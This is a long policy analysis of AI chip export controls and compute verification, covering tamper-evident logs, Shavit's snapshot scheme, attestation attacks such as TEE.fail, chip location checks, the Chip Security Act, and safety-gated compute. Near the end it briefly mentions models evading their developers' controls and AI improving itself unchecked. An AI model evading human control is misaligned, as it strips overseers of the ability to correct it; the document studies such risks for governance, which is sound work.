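Read literally, this would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open model, since anyone could then download its weights. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and they would have to keep models trained on these chips private unless BIS authorised the releases or read the condition more narrowly. The same wording does not apply to a Chinese developer that buys H200s for its own use and rents none of them out. That developer must still avoid military and other forbidden users, but it faces no express limit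 on publishing its weights.

#### The volume cap

The cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received. The explanatory part of the rule counts units, while the binding text counts aggregate TPP. For a single model of chip the two methods give the same answer. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, with a combined TPP of:

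500,000 × 15,800 = 7.9 billion

The methods could give different limits if an exporter combined several chips in one application. Suppose it had sold 100,000 H200s in the United States and 100,000 of a weaker chip with a TPP of 4,000. Counting each product separately, it could send 50,000 H200s to China. Pooling the TPP of both, it could send about 62,700 H200s if it sent none of the weaker chip. The explanatory text refers to shipments of "that product", which supports the lower figure.

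The cap is based on a chip's American sales from its launch until the date of the application. A popular older chip can therefore have a large allowance in China even after American developers have moved to a newer one. The cap keeps the United States ahead in the number of each chip, but it does not set a fixed limit on China's total computing power.

BIS expected the policy to bring 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but it is not realistically enough to collect customer procedures from a Chinese data centre, list its remote users and document years of American sales.

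#### Licences and sales

In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for customers in China, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. The Chinese government wants the country's companies to buy Chinese accelerators, so the American conditions were not the only obstacle to sales.

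The programme provides no evidence about whether the customer checks worked during that period, because no chips had been installed. A granted licence shows that officials accepted the exporter's paperwork. The checks will be tested harder when a Chinese data centre starts renting out the chips.

### Can anyone check the conditions?

Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the H200 policy unenforceable when it appeared. The rule requires a US exporter to vouch for users it will never meet, relying on the word of a buyer that wants the chips. BIS promises to confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data centre without the Chinese government's cooperation. Chinese law also restricts companies from handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without permission,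 so a buyer that wanted to use access logs to show it had complied might need Beijing's approval to send them.

Defenders of the Gulf sales have argued that large AI systems are hard to hide. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that the chips sit in racks about eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so officials can easily check whether they are where they should be. This is a fair answer to worries about smuggling, because fewer than 500 racks of GB300s per company is a manageable number to count, especially if the host government lets inspectors in. It is a weaker answer to worries about customers who use the racks over a network, because every rack would still be in place.

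A second defence is deterrence, since an exporter that knowingly submits a false certification risks criminal penalties and a buyer caught cheating may lose its future supply. Even when officials cannot routinely check compliance, written conditions let them compare a leaked contract or a whistleblower's evidence with what the company promised. But if a buyer deceives the exporter, the exporter may not have committed an offence, and the buyer may be beyond the reach of American courts.

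| | Validated data centres | Gulf approvals | H200 exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A committee of US departments before approval; officials through records and visits afterwards | BIS, with reports from the companies and possible help from host governments | A US laboratory for the chips; mainly the exporter and buyer for their use |
| What is public | The rules and the entries for approved companies | Announced quantities and a general reference to conditions | The standard conditions, but not the individual applications |
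| Likely response to a breach | Removal from the list, so that further shipments need licences | Suspension of the approval or refusal of the next batch | Penalties for false statements and refusal of further licences |
| What stays in place | Chips already delivered | Chips already delivered | Chips already delivered and copied model weights |

Confidentiality makes the critics' case harder to test. US export law generally protects the information in licence applications, partly because it includes prices, customers and security arrangements. Outsiders can read the H200 rule's standard conditions but cannot see whether BIS added stricter ones for a particular buyer. For the Gulf approvals, they can see the quantities but not the full terms. Officials could protect company secrets and still publish the number of inspections, the share of chips they located and the number of customers whose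 identity they confirmed.

The critics' case is strongest on remote users and model weights in China, where almost all the evidence would come from the suspected party. It is weaker on the Gulf, where inspections are practical and the buyers are waiting for more chips. Even there, inspectors would need access logs that G42 or Humain could not edit undetected before a visit.

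## Making logs hard to falsify

Operators write their own logs, so one that breaks the rules can also falsify the record. G42 keeps the records of its own Regulated Technology Environment, and a developer with its own cluster has no outside provider whose records could contradict its log. A dishonest operator can alter an entry afterwards, write a false one at the time, or run some machines without logging them. Cryptography makes later alterations easy to detect. To catch false or missing entries, an inspector needs evidence that the operator does not control, such as signatures from the chips, copies of network traffic, a rerun of the work, or a physical visit.

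### Hash chains and outside timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows how to find another file with the same hash. In a hash chain, the operator calculates each log entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

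Suppose an operator logs how many H100s a Chinese company uses each day, and the company uses 700 on Monday and 900 on Tuesday. In a toy version of the hash chain, the operator multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the day's chip count and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. If the chain starts at 1, Monday's hash is 31 × 1 + 700 = 731. For Tuesday, 31 × 731 + 900 = 23,561, which leaves a remainder of 630, so Tuesday's hash is 630.

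| Entry | Chips, original log | Hash | Chips, altered log | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 700 | 731 | 700 | 731 |
| Tuesday | 900 | 630 | 700 | 430 |
| Wednesday | 700 | 290 | 700 | 72 |

Tuesday's use exceeded the roughly 760 H100s that § 744.24 allows without a licence. If the operator later changes Tuesday's entry from 900 to 700, Wednesday's hash also changes, even though Wednesday's entry stays the same. The toy function has only 997 possible results, compared with about 10^77 for SHA-256, a standard hash function. With so few results, the operator could easily find a false entry that produces the same hash.

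The operator could recalculate the whole chain and pass off the new version as the original, so someone outside must hold a copy of the old hash. Each evening the operator sends the latest hash to a regulator or a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs it. If the service stamped the hash 290 on Wednesday, a log whose final hash is 72 cannot be the one the operator held that evening. The hash does not reveal the log's contents, as long as the operator adds random characters to entries that someone might guess.

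But the operator might have written 700 on Tuesday in the first place. The chain would then have ended in 72 from the start, and the timestamp would match it. It would also match if the other 200 chips were in a second building with no log. A chain and a timestamp show that a record existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the original entries were true or complete.

### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

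*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed testing whether a log is true by tying it to the model the chips were training. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip at random moments, copy those weights to the developer's storage and record their hash. In Shavit's examples, this happens about once every ten days on each chip. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that only it can write to, or sign the hash and send it to a server the inspector trusts.

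A snapshot is only a list of numbers from a fragment of a model, so the developer also keeps a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and periodic full copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The developer first gives the inspector hashes of the transcript, which commit the developer to its contents. The developer then shows the originals only inside a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks.

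There the inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original run. If W is the later checkpoint in the transcript and W′ is the result of the rerun, the inspector accepts the segment when:

distance between W and W′ < ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because two honest runs never match exactly. Chips add many numbers in an order that can vary, and they round as they go. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the chip adds from left to right, since it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Such differences grow over thousands of steps, which is another reason to rerun short segments. The tolerance must be wide enough that the inspector doesn't reject honest developers, but narrow enough to make forgery difficult.

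An inspector could learn far more from a genuine transcript than from the telemetry researchers have used to try to classify workloads. The inspector could add up the compute used, search the training data for code that exploits security flaws, or run the finished model through an agreed test. The developer would not have to hand over its data or weights, because the checks would run inside the trusted cluster.

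#### Forged transcripts

The rerun comes from an earlier technique called proof of learning, which lets a developer prove that it trained a particular model. Other researchers have found ways to forge those proofs. Shavit's version must withstand a better-equipped forger, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute to fake a run than the original run took. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

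Some kinds of forgery have simple remedies. A developer could report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the inspector can reproduce from a short seed. Honest developers often continue training an existing model, however, so the inspector would need that model's transcript too. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before the run, when it cannot yet know which weights the firmware will record. This does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

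#### How many chips to inspect

One snapshot from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it, so the inspector needs to reach at least one of the chips that took part. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula reduces to:

inspections = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − r × q)

Here *p* is the desired chance of detection, *r* is the share of the developer's chips used in the run, and *q* is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot in the period an inspection covers. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, *q* is 1 − e^(−3), or about 0.95.

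Take a developer that owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. At full speed, about 4,030 chips could finish it in a year, so *r* is 0.0403. For a 90% chance of detection, the inspector needs:

log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.0403 × 0.95) ≈ 59

With rounding, this comes to five chips a month, or 60 a year. Shavit's figures for other cases show how strongly the number depends on the size of the run:

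| Size of the run | 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips owned | 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | Too few chips for the run | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

In practice, chips run well below full speed, so a real run would need more of them and be easier to find. But a snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit doesn't prove a violation. The guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach twice the limit, unless the inspector halves the figure used in the formula.

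Several companies could also collude, each contributing a few chips. Shavit would address this by treating all the world's chips as one pool. If the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 were all H100s, catching a run of 10^26 operations would take about 12,000 inspections a year. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so a dozen people could do them all. The number of visits is therefore a smaller obstacle than access to the buildings.

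#### Chips missing from the list

The arithmetic assumes that the inspector has a complete list of chips. An unlisted chip cannot be selected, however many inspections take place. By Shavit's figures, a developer with 5,000 unlisted H100s could complete the run in the example within a year without the inspector finding anything.

Shavit would start a directory of chips at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable ones. The directory would record each chip's owner and any resale or scrapping. Inspectors would check the serial numbers of sampled chips against it. The Megaspeed investigations, in which two governments struggled to trace servers through Singapore and Malaysia, suggest that the directory would be hard to maintain after the first sale.

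Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find or upgrade them. Suppliers have since sold millions more. Firmware also cannot reliably distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer had agreed to have monitored.

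### Evidence from outside the chip

Changing the firmware on millions of chips would require the cooperation of their makers, and much of the later work relies on evidence from other sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines two independent layers: network devices would log a random sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors would measure physical signals from the machines. Trusted chips would then rerun part of the declared work to check whether it fits the evidence.

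#### Fingerprints of network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to an inspector. The operator has to store the messages themselves. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator delivers the matching messages to a secure facility. Machines there rerun the declared work and compare the results without showing the inspector the messages' contents.

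The sampling follows the same formula as the search for missing servers in the Megaspeed case. With 3,200 challenges, the inspector has a 96% chance of detecting an operator that has falsified one record in a thousand. The number of challenges needed does not grow with total traffic, but a stolen or secretly trained model might account for less than one record in a thousand. The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up about 1.3 terabytes. If a data centre sends out 100 terabytes a day for 90 days, the weights would make up about 0.015% of its traffic. If all records were the same size, the inspector would need about 20,000 challenges for a 95% chance of finding one that belonged to the model.

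An operator could also hide a message in the exact timing of its data packets or in rarely used parts of their headers, so the device retimes each packet and replaces those header parts with random numbers that the two sides generate together. The operator, in turn, might worry that the device leaks secrets to the inspector. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

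The proposal estimates that a demonstration device, not yet built, would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Storage could cost more. Chatbot services often send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of formatting. An operator that sends out a trillion tokens a day would therefore have to store about 200 terabytes of formatting a day, and keep it for as long as the rules required. Its customers might object more to how long the logs are kept than to the cost, since the logs would contain their private conversations.

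The device is meant to stop a forbidden model from leaving by cable, so someone also has to watch the building for people carrying out drives or connecting a hidden line. It would not stop an operator from training the model, and it does nothing about clusters that the inspector has not found.

#### Rerunning inference and balancing the accounts

Inference is hard to rerun exactly because a language model normally chooses each token partly at random. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) had the operator and the checker use the same random seed, so that an honest rerun nearly always chooses the same tokens. They needed no more than 300 tokens of output to detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Compression is a milder change than swapping in another model, so the result is encouraging for checks on declared inference.

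*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a form of compute accounting in which an inspector adds up the declared work they have verified and subtracts it from the most that the chips could have done. If the remaining capacity is too small for a forbidden run, none took place.

Declared and actual compute can differ for innocent reasons. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, so a run declared as 10^25 operations might involve 1.5 × 10^25. Low utilisation leaves a much larger gap. A cluster that works at 34% of its peak speed leaves about twice as much capacity unused as it uses, and the inspector has to find out whether the chips were really waiting during that time.

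Electrical measurements could help inspectors detect false declarations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses supply-current readings from an Nvidia H200, including some recorded while training took place during periods declared as inference. The inspector only has to check the operator's declaration, which is a narrower task than identifying an unknown job.

### Confidential computing and attestation

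A chip can also provide evidence of which firmware and settings it started with. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures. When the chip starts, it hashes its firmware and settings. A customer or inspector then sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. Because the number is random, nobody could have recorded the response in advance. The customer or inspector compares the hashes with the manufacturer's list of approved versions.

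An Nvidia H100 can sign a statement proving that it is genuine, runs approved firmware and has its confidential mode on. The statement does not identify the model the chip is training. The server's main processor can provide evidence about the customer's software by signing a separate statement about the virtual machine.

In confidential computing, the main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. The cloud company can start and stop the virtual machine but cannot read the customer's code, data or weights. This appeals to developers that rent from a competitor, as several leading ones do.

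The same protection can block monitoring. In confidential mode, the H100 turns off its detailed performance counters because they might leak information about the customer's work. The provider still has its billing, power and traffic records but loses the readings that would best narrow its estimate of total operations.

Attestation could also support monitoring, if the rules required it. A customer could run a small, published counting program alongside its own software inside the protected machine. The processor would sign a statement that the program was present and unaltered, and the program would report only the number of operations. Shavit's snapshots rely on the same principle. The chip would run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that keep a log. The chip would also have to reject versions that predate the logging requirement. As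 Shavit notes, Nvidia once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, though miners eventually got around the limit.

#### Known attacks

Attestation works best against someone who can reach a machine only over a network. The operator of a data centre can physically handle the hardware, and Shavit warns that unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. If the operator extracts the secret key, it can sign anything.

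In October 2025, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems. They called the attack TEE.fail and showed that it also undermined the confidential mode of Nvidia GPUs, which relies on the main processor. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their protection.

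Shavit proposes inspecting a sample of chips, because most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are hard to hide. Inspection is less effective against a probe that fits between the memory and its socket, since an operator could remove the probe before a visit. Tamper-evident seals on the whole server would help more.

Other attacks exploit firmware mistakes, which the manufacturer can usually correct with an update, or recover keys from small variations in power use and timing. A government might also alter chips before delivery. According to a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite, an update cannot repair such an alteration, and no single check on design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Cankaya and colleagues avoided shared processors in their network device partly for this reason.

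### Checking where a chip is

Location is easier to verify than workload, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures the delay:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply to a server takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still in southern Malaysia and not in China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is ambiguous, because the network may be busy or the operator may have added delay. The operator cannot shorten the delay caused by distance, so a smuggler would need to leave the chip's secret key near the server and have another device answer with it.

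On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software uses server telemetry and network delay to infer whether GPUs are at their authorised sites. It covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is a small part of the world's stock. Nvidia has given South-East Asian cloud companies an incentive to join the programme by making it a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

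An operator that controls its own servers could switch the software off. Nvidia would notice that the software had stopped reporting, but it would have to decide whether the cause was a fault or a theft, and it would lose sales if it cut off a large customer. Like any location check, the software also does not detect hidden remote users.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that by December 3, 2026, he had returned to the post after resigning and had told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. The hearing helped a bill that had been before Congress for a year and a half.

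The original version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. By June 2026 the text was longer and more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, would give the department a year and let it choose among several mechanisms:

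| Mechanism | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | Which chips are present on the day | An operator may know the date in advance |
| Signed statements from a US company or another entity that Commerce trusts | That the company accounts for all its chips | Depends on the company's honesty and control of the site |
| Location checks through a trusted server | That the chip, or its key, is close enough | Stolen keys and slow networks |
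| Anything else that Commerce finds convincing | Depends on the method | Commerce has to judge it |

The bill's "attestations" are signed statements from a company, not from a chip. The bill requires only "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors would not have to come at random or at very short notice. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill.

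The June text would also let the department record each exported chip's location and current end user, and require suppliers to provide that information. This would be a partial version of the directory Shavit wanted, since the text does not direct the department to cover chips inside the United States. The text's security requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred, so a chip already in a foreign data centre would not need a new mechanism until it changed hands, moved or was put to a different use.

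On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that the House could have voted on that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The package would also direct Commerce to require licences for remote access to AI chips. If the final text keeps the June timetable and becomes law by the end of 2026, Commerce would have to propose its chip-security rules by about September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year.

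#### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, adds that developers have already demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Nvidia has since imposed such checks on some of its customers, which makes it hard to argue that they are infeasible, at least for honest operators. It is not yet known whether the checks can withstand a smuggler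 with a laboratory.

Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature could give attackers a new way into systems that depend on the chips. Nvidia has also said it wants no back doors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features.

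That reply overstates the text. The June version says that nothing in it directs the commerce secretary to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a set area, or anything that meaningfully weakens cybersecurity. It does not ban these features, and the secretary may accept "various other mechanisms". Still, a location check does not need a kill switch. Signing a random number gives the server no control over the chip, although any new software may contain mistakes.

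The strength of the privacy objection also depends on the mechanism. A delay measurement reveals roughly where a chip is but nothing about its work. Fleet software that collects telemetry could reveal more, and a government record of every foreign data centre's chips and users would be valuable to spies and competitors. The June text would have Commerce explain how its rules apply in countries that restrict data exports, and prioritize confidentiality when it later considers stronger mechanisms.

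Chipmakers also fear that foreign customers will prefer products without tracking. The bill requires Commerce to estimate the costs before it chooses a mechanism, and does not direct it to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not solved the problem. Some companies would gain from the law, and in June 2026 a group of businesses that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

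## Making access to compute depend on safety evaluations

Officials could use chips that prove their location and logs that nobody can edit to learn where a developer trained a model and for how long, but not whether the model is dangerous. Most of the conditions described so far concern the customer's name, owners and country. A well-known American company could meet those conditions while training a more dangerous model than a start-up that hides its owner. A safety condition instead concerns what the developer has shown about its model and its precautions.

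A safety milestone is a stated test, evaluation or safeguard that a developer must complete before getting more compute. No government is known to have imposed one on commercial cloud customers, but several proposals and one short-lived presidential order contain parts of such a scheme.

### Proof of notification

In the simplest version, suggested by Heim and colleagues, a provider would release compute for a run above a legal threshold only after the developer proved that it had notified the government. The developer would file its notice, the agency would issue a receipt, and the provider would check that the receipt matched the customer and the size of the order, without having to assess the model.

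Heim and colleagues also describe a stricter arrangement in which the developer needs the government's approval. The agency could withhold approval until the developer did more testing, which it cannot do if it only receives notices. The cloud provider could pause a run that used more compute than the agency had approved, and could slow the customer's access or cut its allotment while officials investigated a problem.

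A receipt shows that the developer filed a notice, but the notice may be false. The provider can compare the declared size of the run with its own billing records, but it cannot check a safety test that way.

The idea also needs a duty to notify. Executive Order 14110 created that duty in the United States, but it has been revoked, so an American provider can no longer ask for a notice filed under it. Heim and colleagues listed three requirements for enforcement: formal rules on when developers may use compute at a given scale, channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority. A provider could write a safety condition into its own terms of service without any of these, but it would risk losing customers to less demanding competitors.

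### Data centres on federal land

President Biden came closest to attaching safety duties to the machines themselves. Six days before leaving office, he signed Executive Order 14141, which offered developers federal land for large AI data centres. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites, choose tenants by the end of June 2025, and aim for full operation by the end of 2027. Applicants had to describe the AI training they planned and how they would protect the site.

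The order told the two departments to write these terms into the leases, as far as their legal powers allowed:

| Subject | What the tenant would have to do |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow government-selected standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights |
| Evaluation | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to cooperate on research and evaluations of models at the site |
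| Investors | Report who financed the data centre and the models, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on security grounds |
| National security | Join in regular assessments of the models' implications, and offer the government access at market rates or better |
| Spare capacity | Plan to offer compute not needed for frontier training to start-ups and small firms |

The evaluation term covered any model that someone developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so it would have applied to models that customers brought in from elsewhere, which a rule about training runs would miss. But the tenant only had to sign an agreement and cooperate. The order set no passing score and had no provision for stopping the computing after a bad result. A department, as the landlord, could perhaps have added such terms to a lease.

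President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a reprint of federal law with notes. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318 (Federal Register, 2025), offers qualifying data-centre projects loans, grants and tax incentives. This was five months before the target date for starting construction, so the evaluation term never applied to a working data centre.

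### Public research computers

Governments also give compute away, and they could attach almost any condition to it. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides researchers with computer time and other tools. The UK's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. CalCompute, the public cluster described in California's SB 53, is still being planned.

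These programmes require applicants to belong to an eligible institution and persuade reviewers that their research is worthwhile. Safety has featured mainly as a research topic. For example, NAIRR's first call sought work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. None of the three programmes is known to make further computing time depend on a model's safety test results. Heim and colleagues cite national compute programmes as evidence that governments can guide AI development by choosing what to support, but this is a weaker form of influence than making access depend on test results.

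A safety milestone would be fairly easy to add, because public programmes already award time in fixed amounts, but it would do little about the largest models. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips with about the same 16-bit speed as the H100. If one project used the whole machine for 90 days at 34% utilisation, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of the threshold in Order 14110.

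### Declared facilities under a treaty

The most demanding proposal would put almost every AI cluster in the world behind a gate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the coalition and each would have a veto. The treaty's rules depend on the size of the training run:

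| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025. The Isambard-AI supercomputer could pass it in under a week.

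Access is conditional only in the middle band. Before a run starts, the developer's government would report the training code, the data and the expected number of operations to the coalition's technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site at the data centre, would then check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

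#### Finding and watching the chips

Developers could evade these rules by training elsewhere, so the treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to move such clusters there and hand over a register of the chips, with their locations, serial numbers and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

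The figure of 16 follows from the thresholds. At full 16-bit speed, that many H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, and to reach the upper limit they would need:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

At 34% utilisation it would take almost six years, so a small group could own a few servers without being able to train a forbidden model quickly enough to be useful. The November 2026 export rule, by comparison, starts to apply at about 760 H100s.

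Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they base their limits on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Other treaty proposals would hand the largest training runs to an international body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one joint laboratory that would take over training runs above 10^23 operations and another with a threshold of 10^24.

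### Bills in Congress

The American bills on AI safety place controls on developers instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and others introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Larger developers would face heavier duties, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). None of these duties would apply to the companies that supply developers' compute.

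Anthropic's proposals also focus on models. In June 2026 the company asked Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones, as Quartz (2026) reported. It then circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test developers and their models periodically, and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack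 or a model evading its developer's controls.

The draft therefore uses the amount of compute to decide which models need testing, but the published accounts don't describe any rule that makes the supply of compute depend on the test results. A gate on training compute would take effect earlier than a government block on release, which would come after the developer already had finished weights that someone could steal.

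The draft angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise part of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft left out some newer ideas because the company was still working out whether they could become law.

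Those ideas come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that AI companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Outside evaluators with access like an employee's would check whether they did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself unchecked. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed a training run. A cloud provider could help enforce a speed limit by capping how many chips a developer can use, but Amodei's September essay relies on the evaluators for verification.

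None of this was law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bills that concern compute, such as the Chip Security Act, deal with where chips are and who uses them.

### A training run released in stages

These proposals can be combined into one hypothetical scheme. For the run from earlier sections, which uses 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, the provider would release the compute in portions, and the developer would have to pass a milestone before each one.

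| Portion | Total chip-hours allowed | What the developer must show first | Log entry that proves it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to 10^25 FLOP (day 6) | 8.3 million | Notice to the government and an outside audit of how it protects the weights | Government receipt and auditor's signature, both tied to a hash of the training plan | The provider, which only checks the documents |
| To 5 × 10^25 (day 29) | 41.3 million | Tests of a checkpoint for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | Hash of the checkpoint, test version, result and evaluator's signature | A public agency, on the evaluator's report |
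| To 10^26 (day 57) | 82.6 million | The same tests on a newer checkpoint, and tests for evading human control | The same, with a record linking the new checkpoint to the last | The agency |
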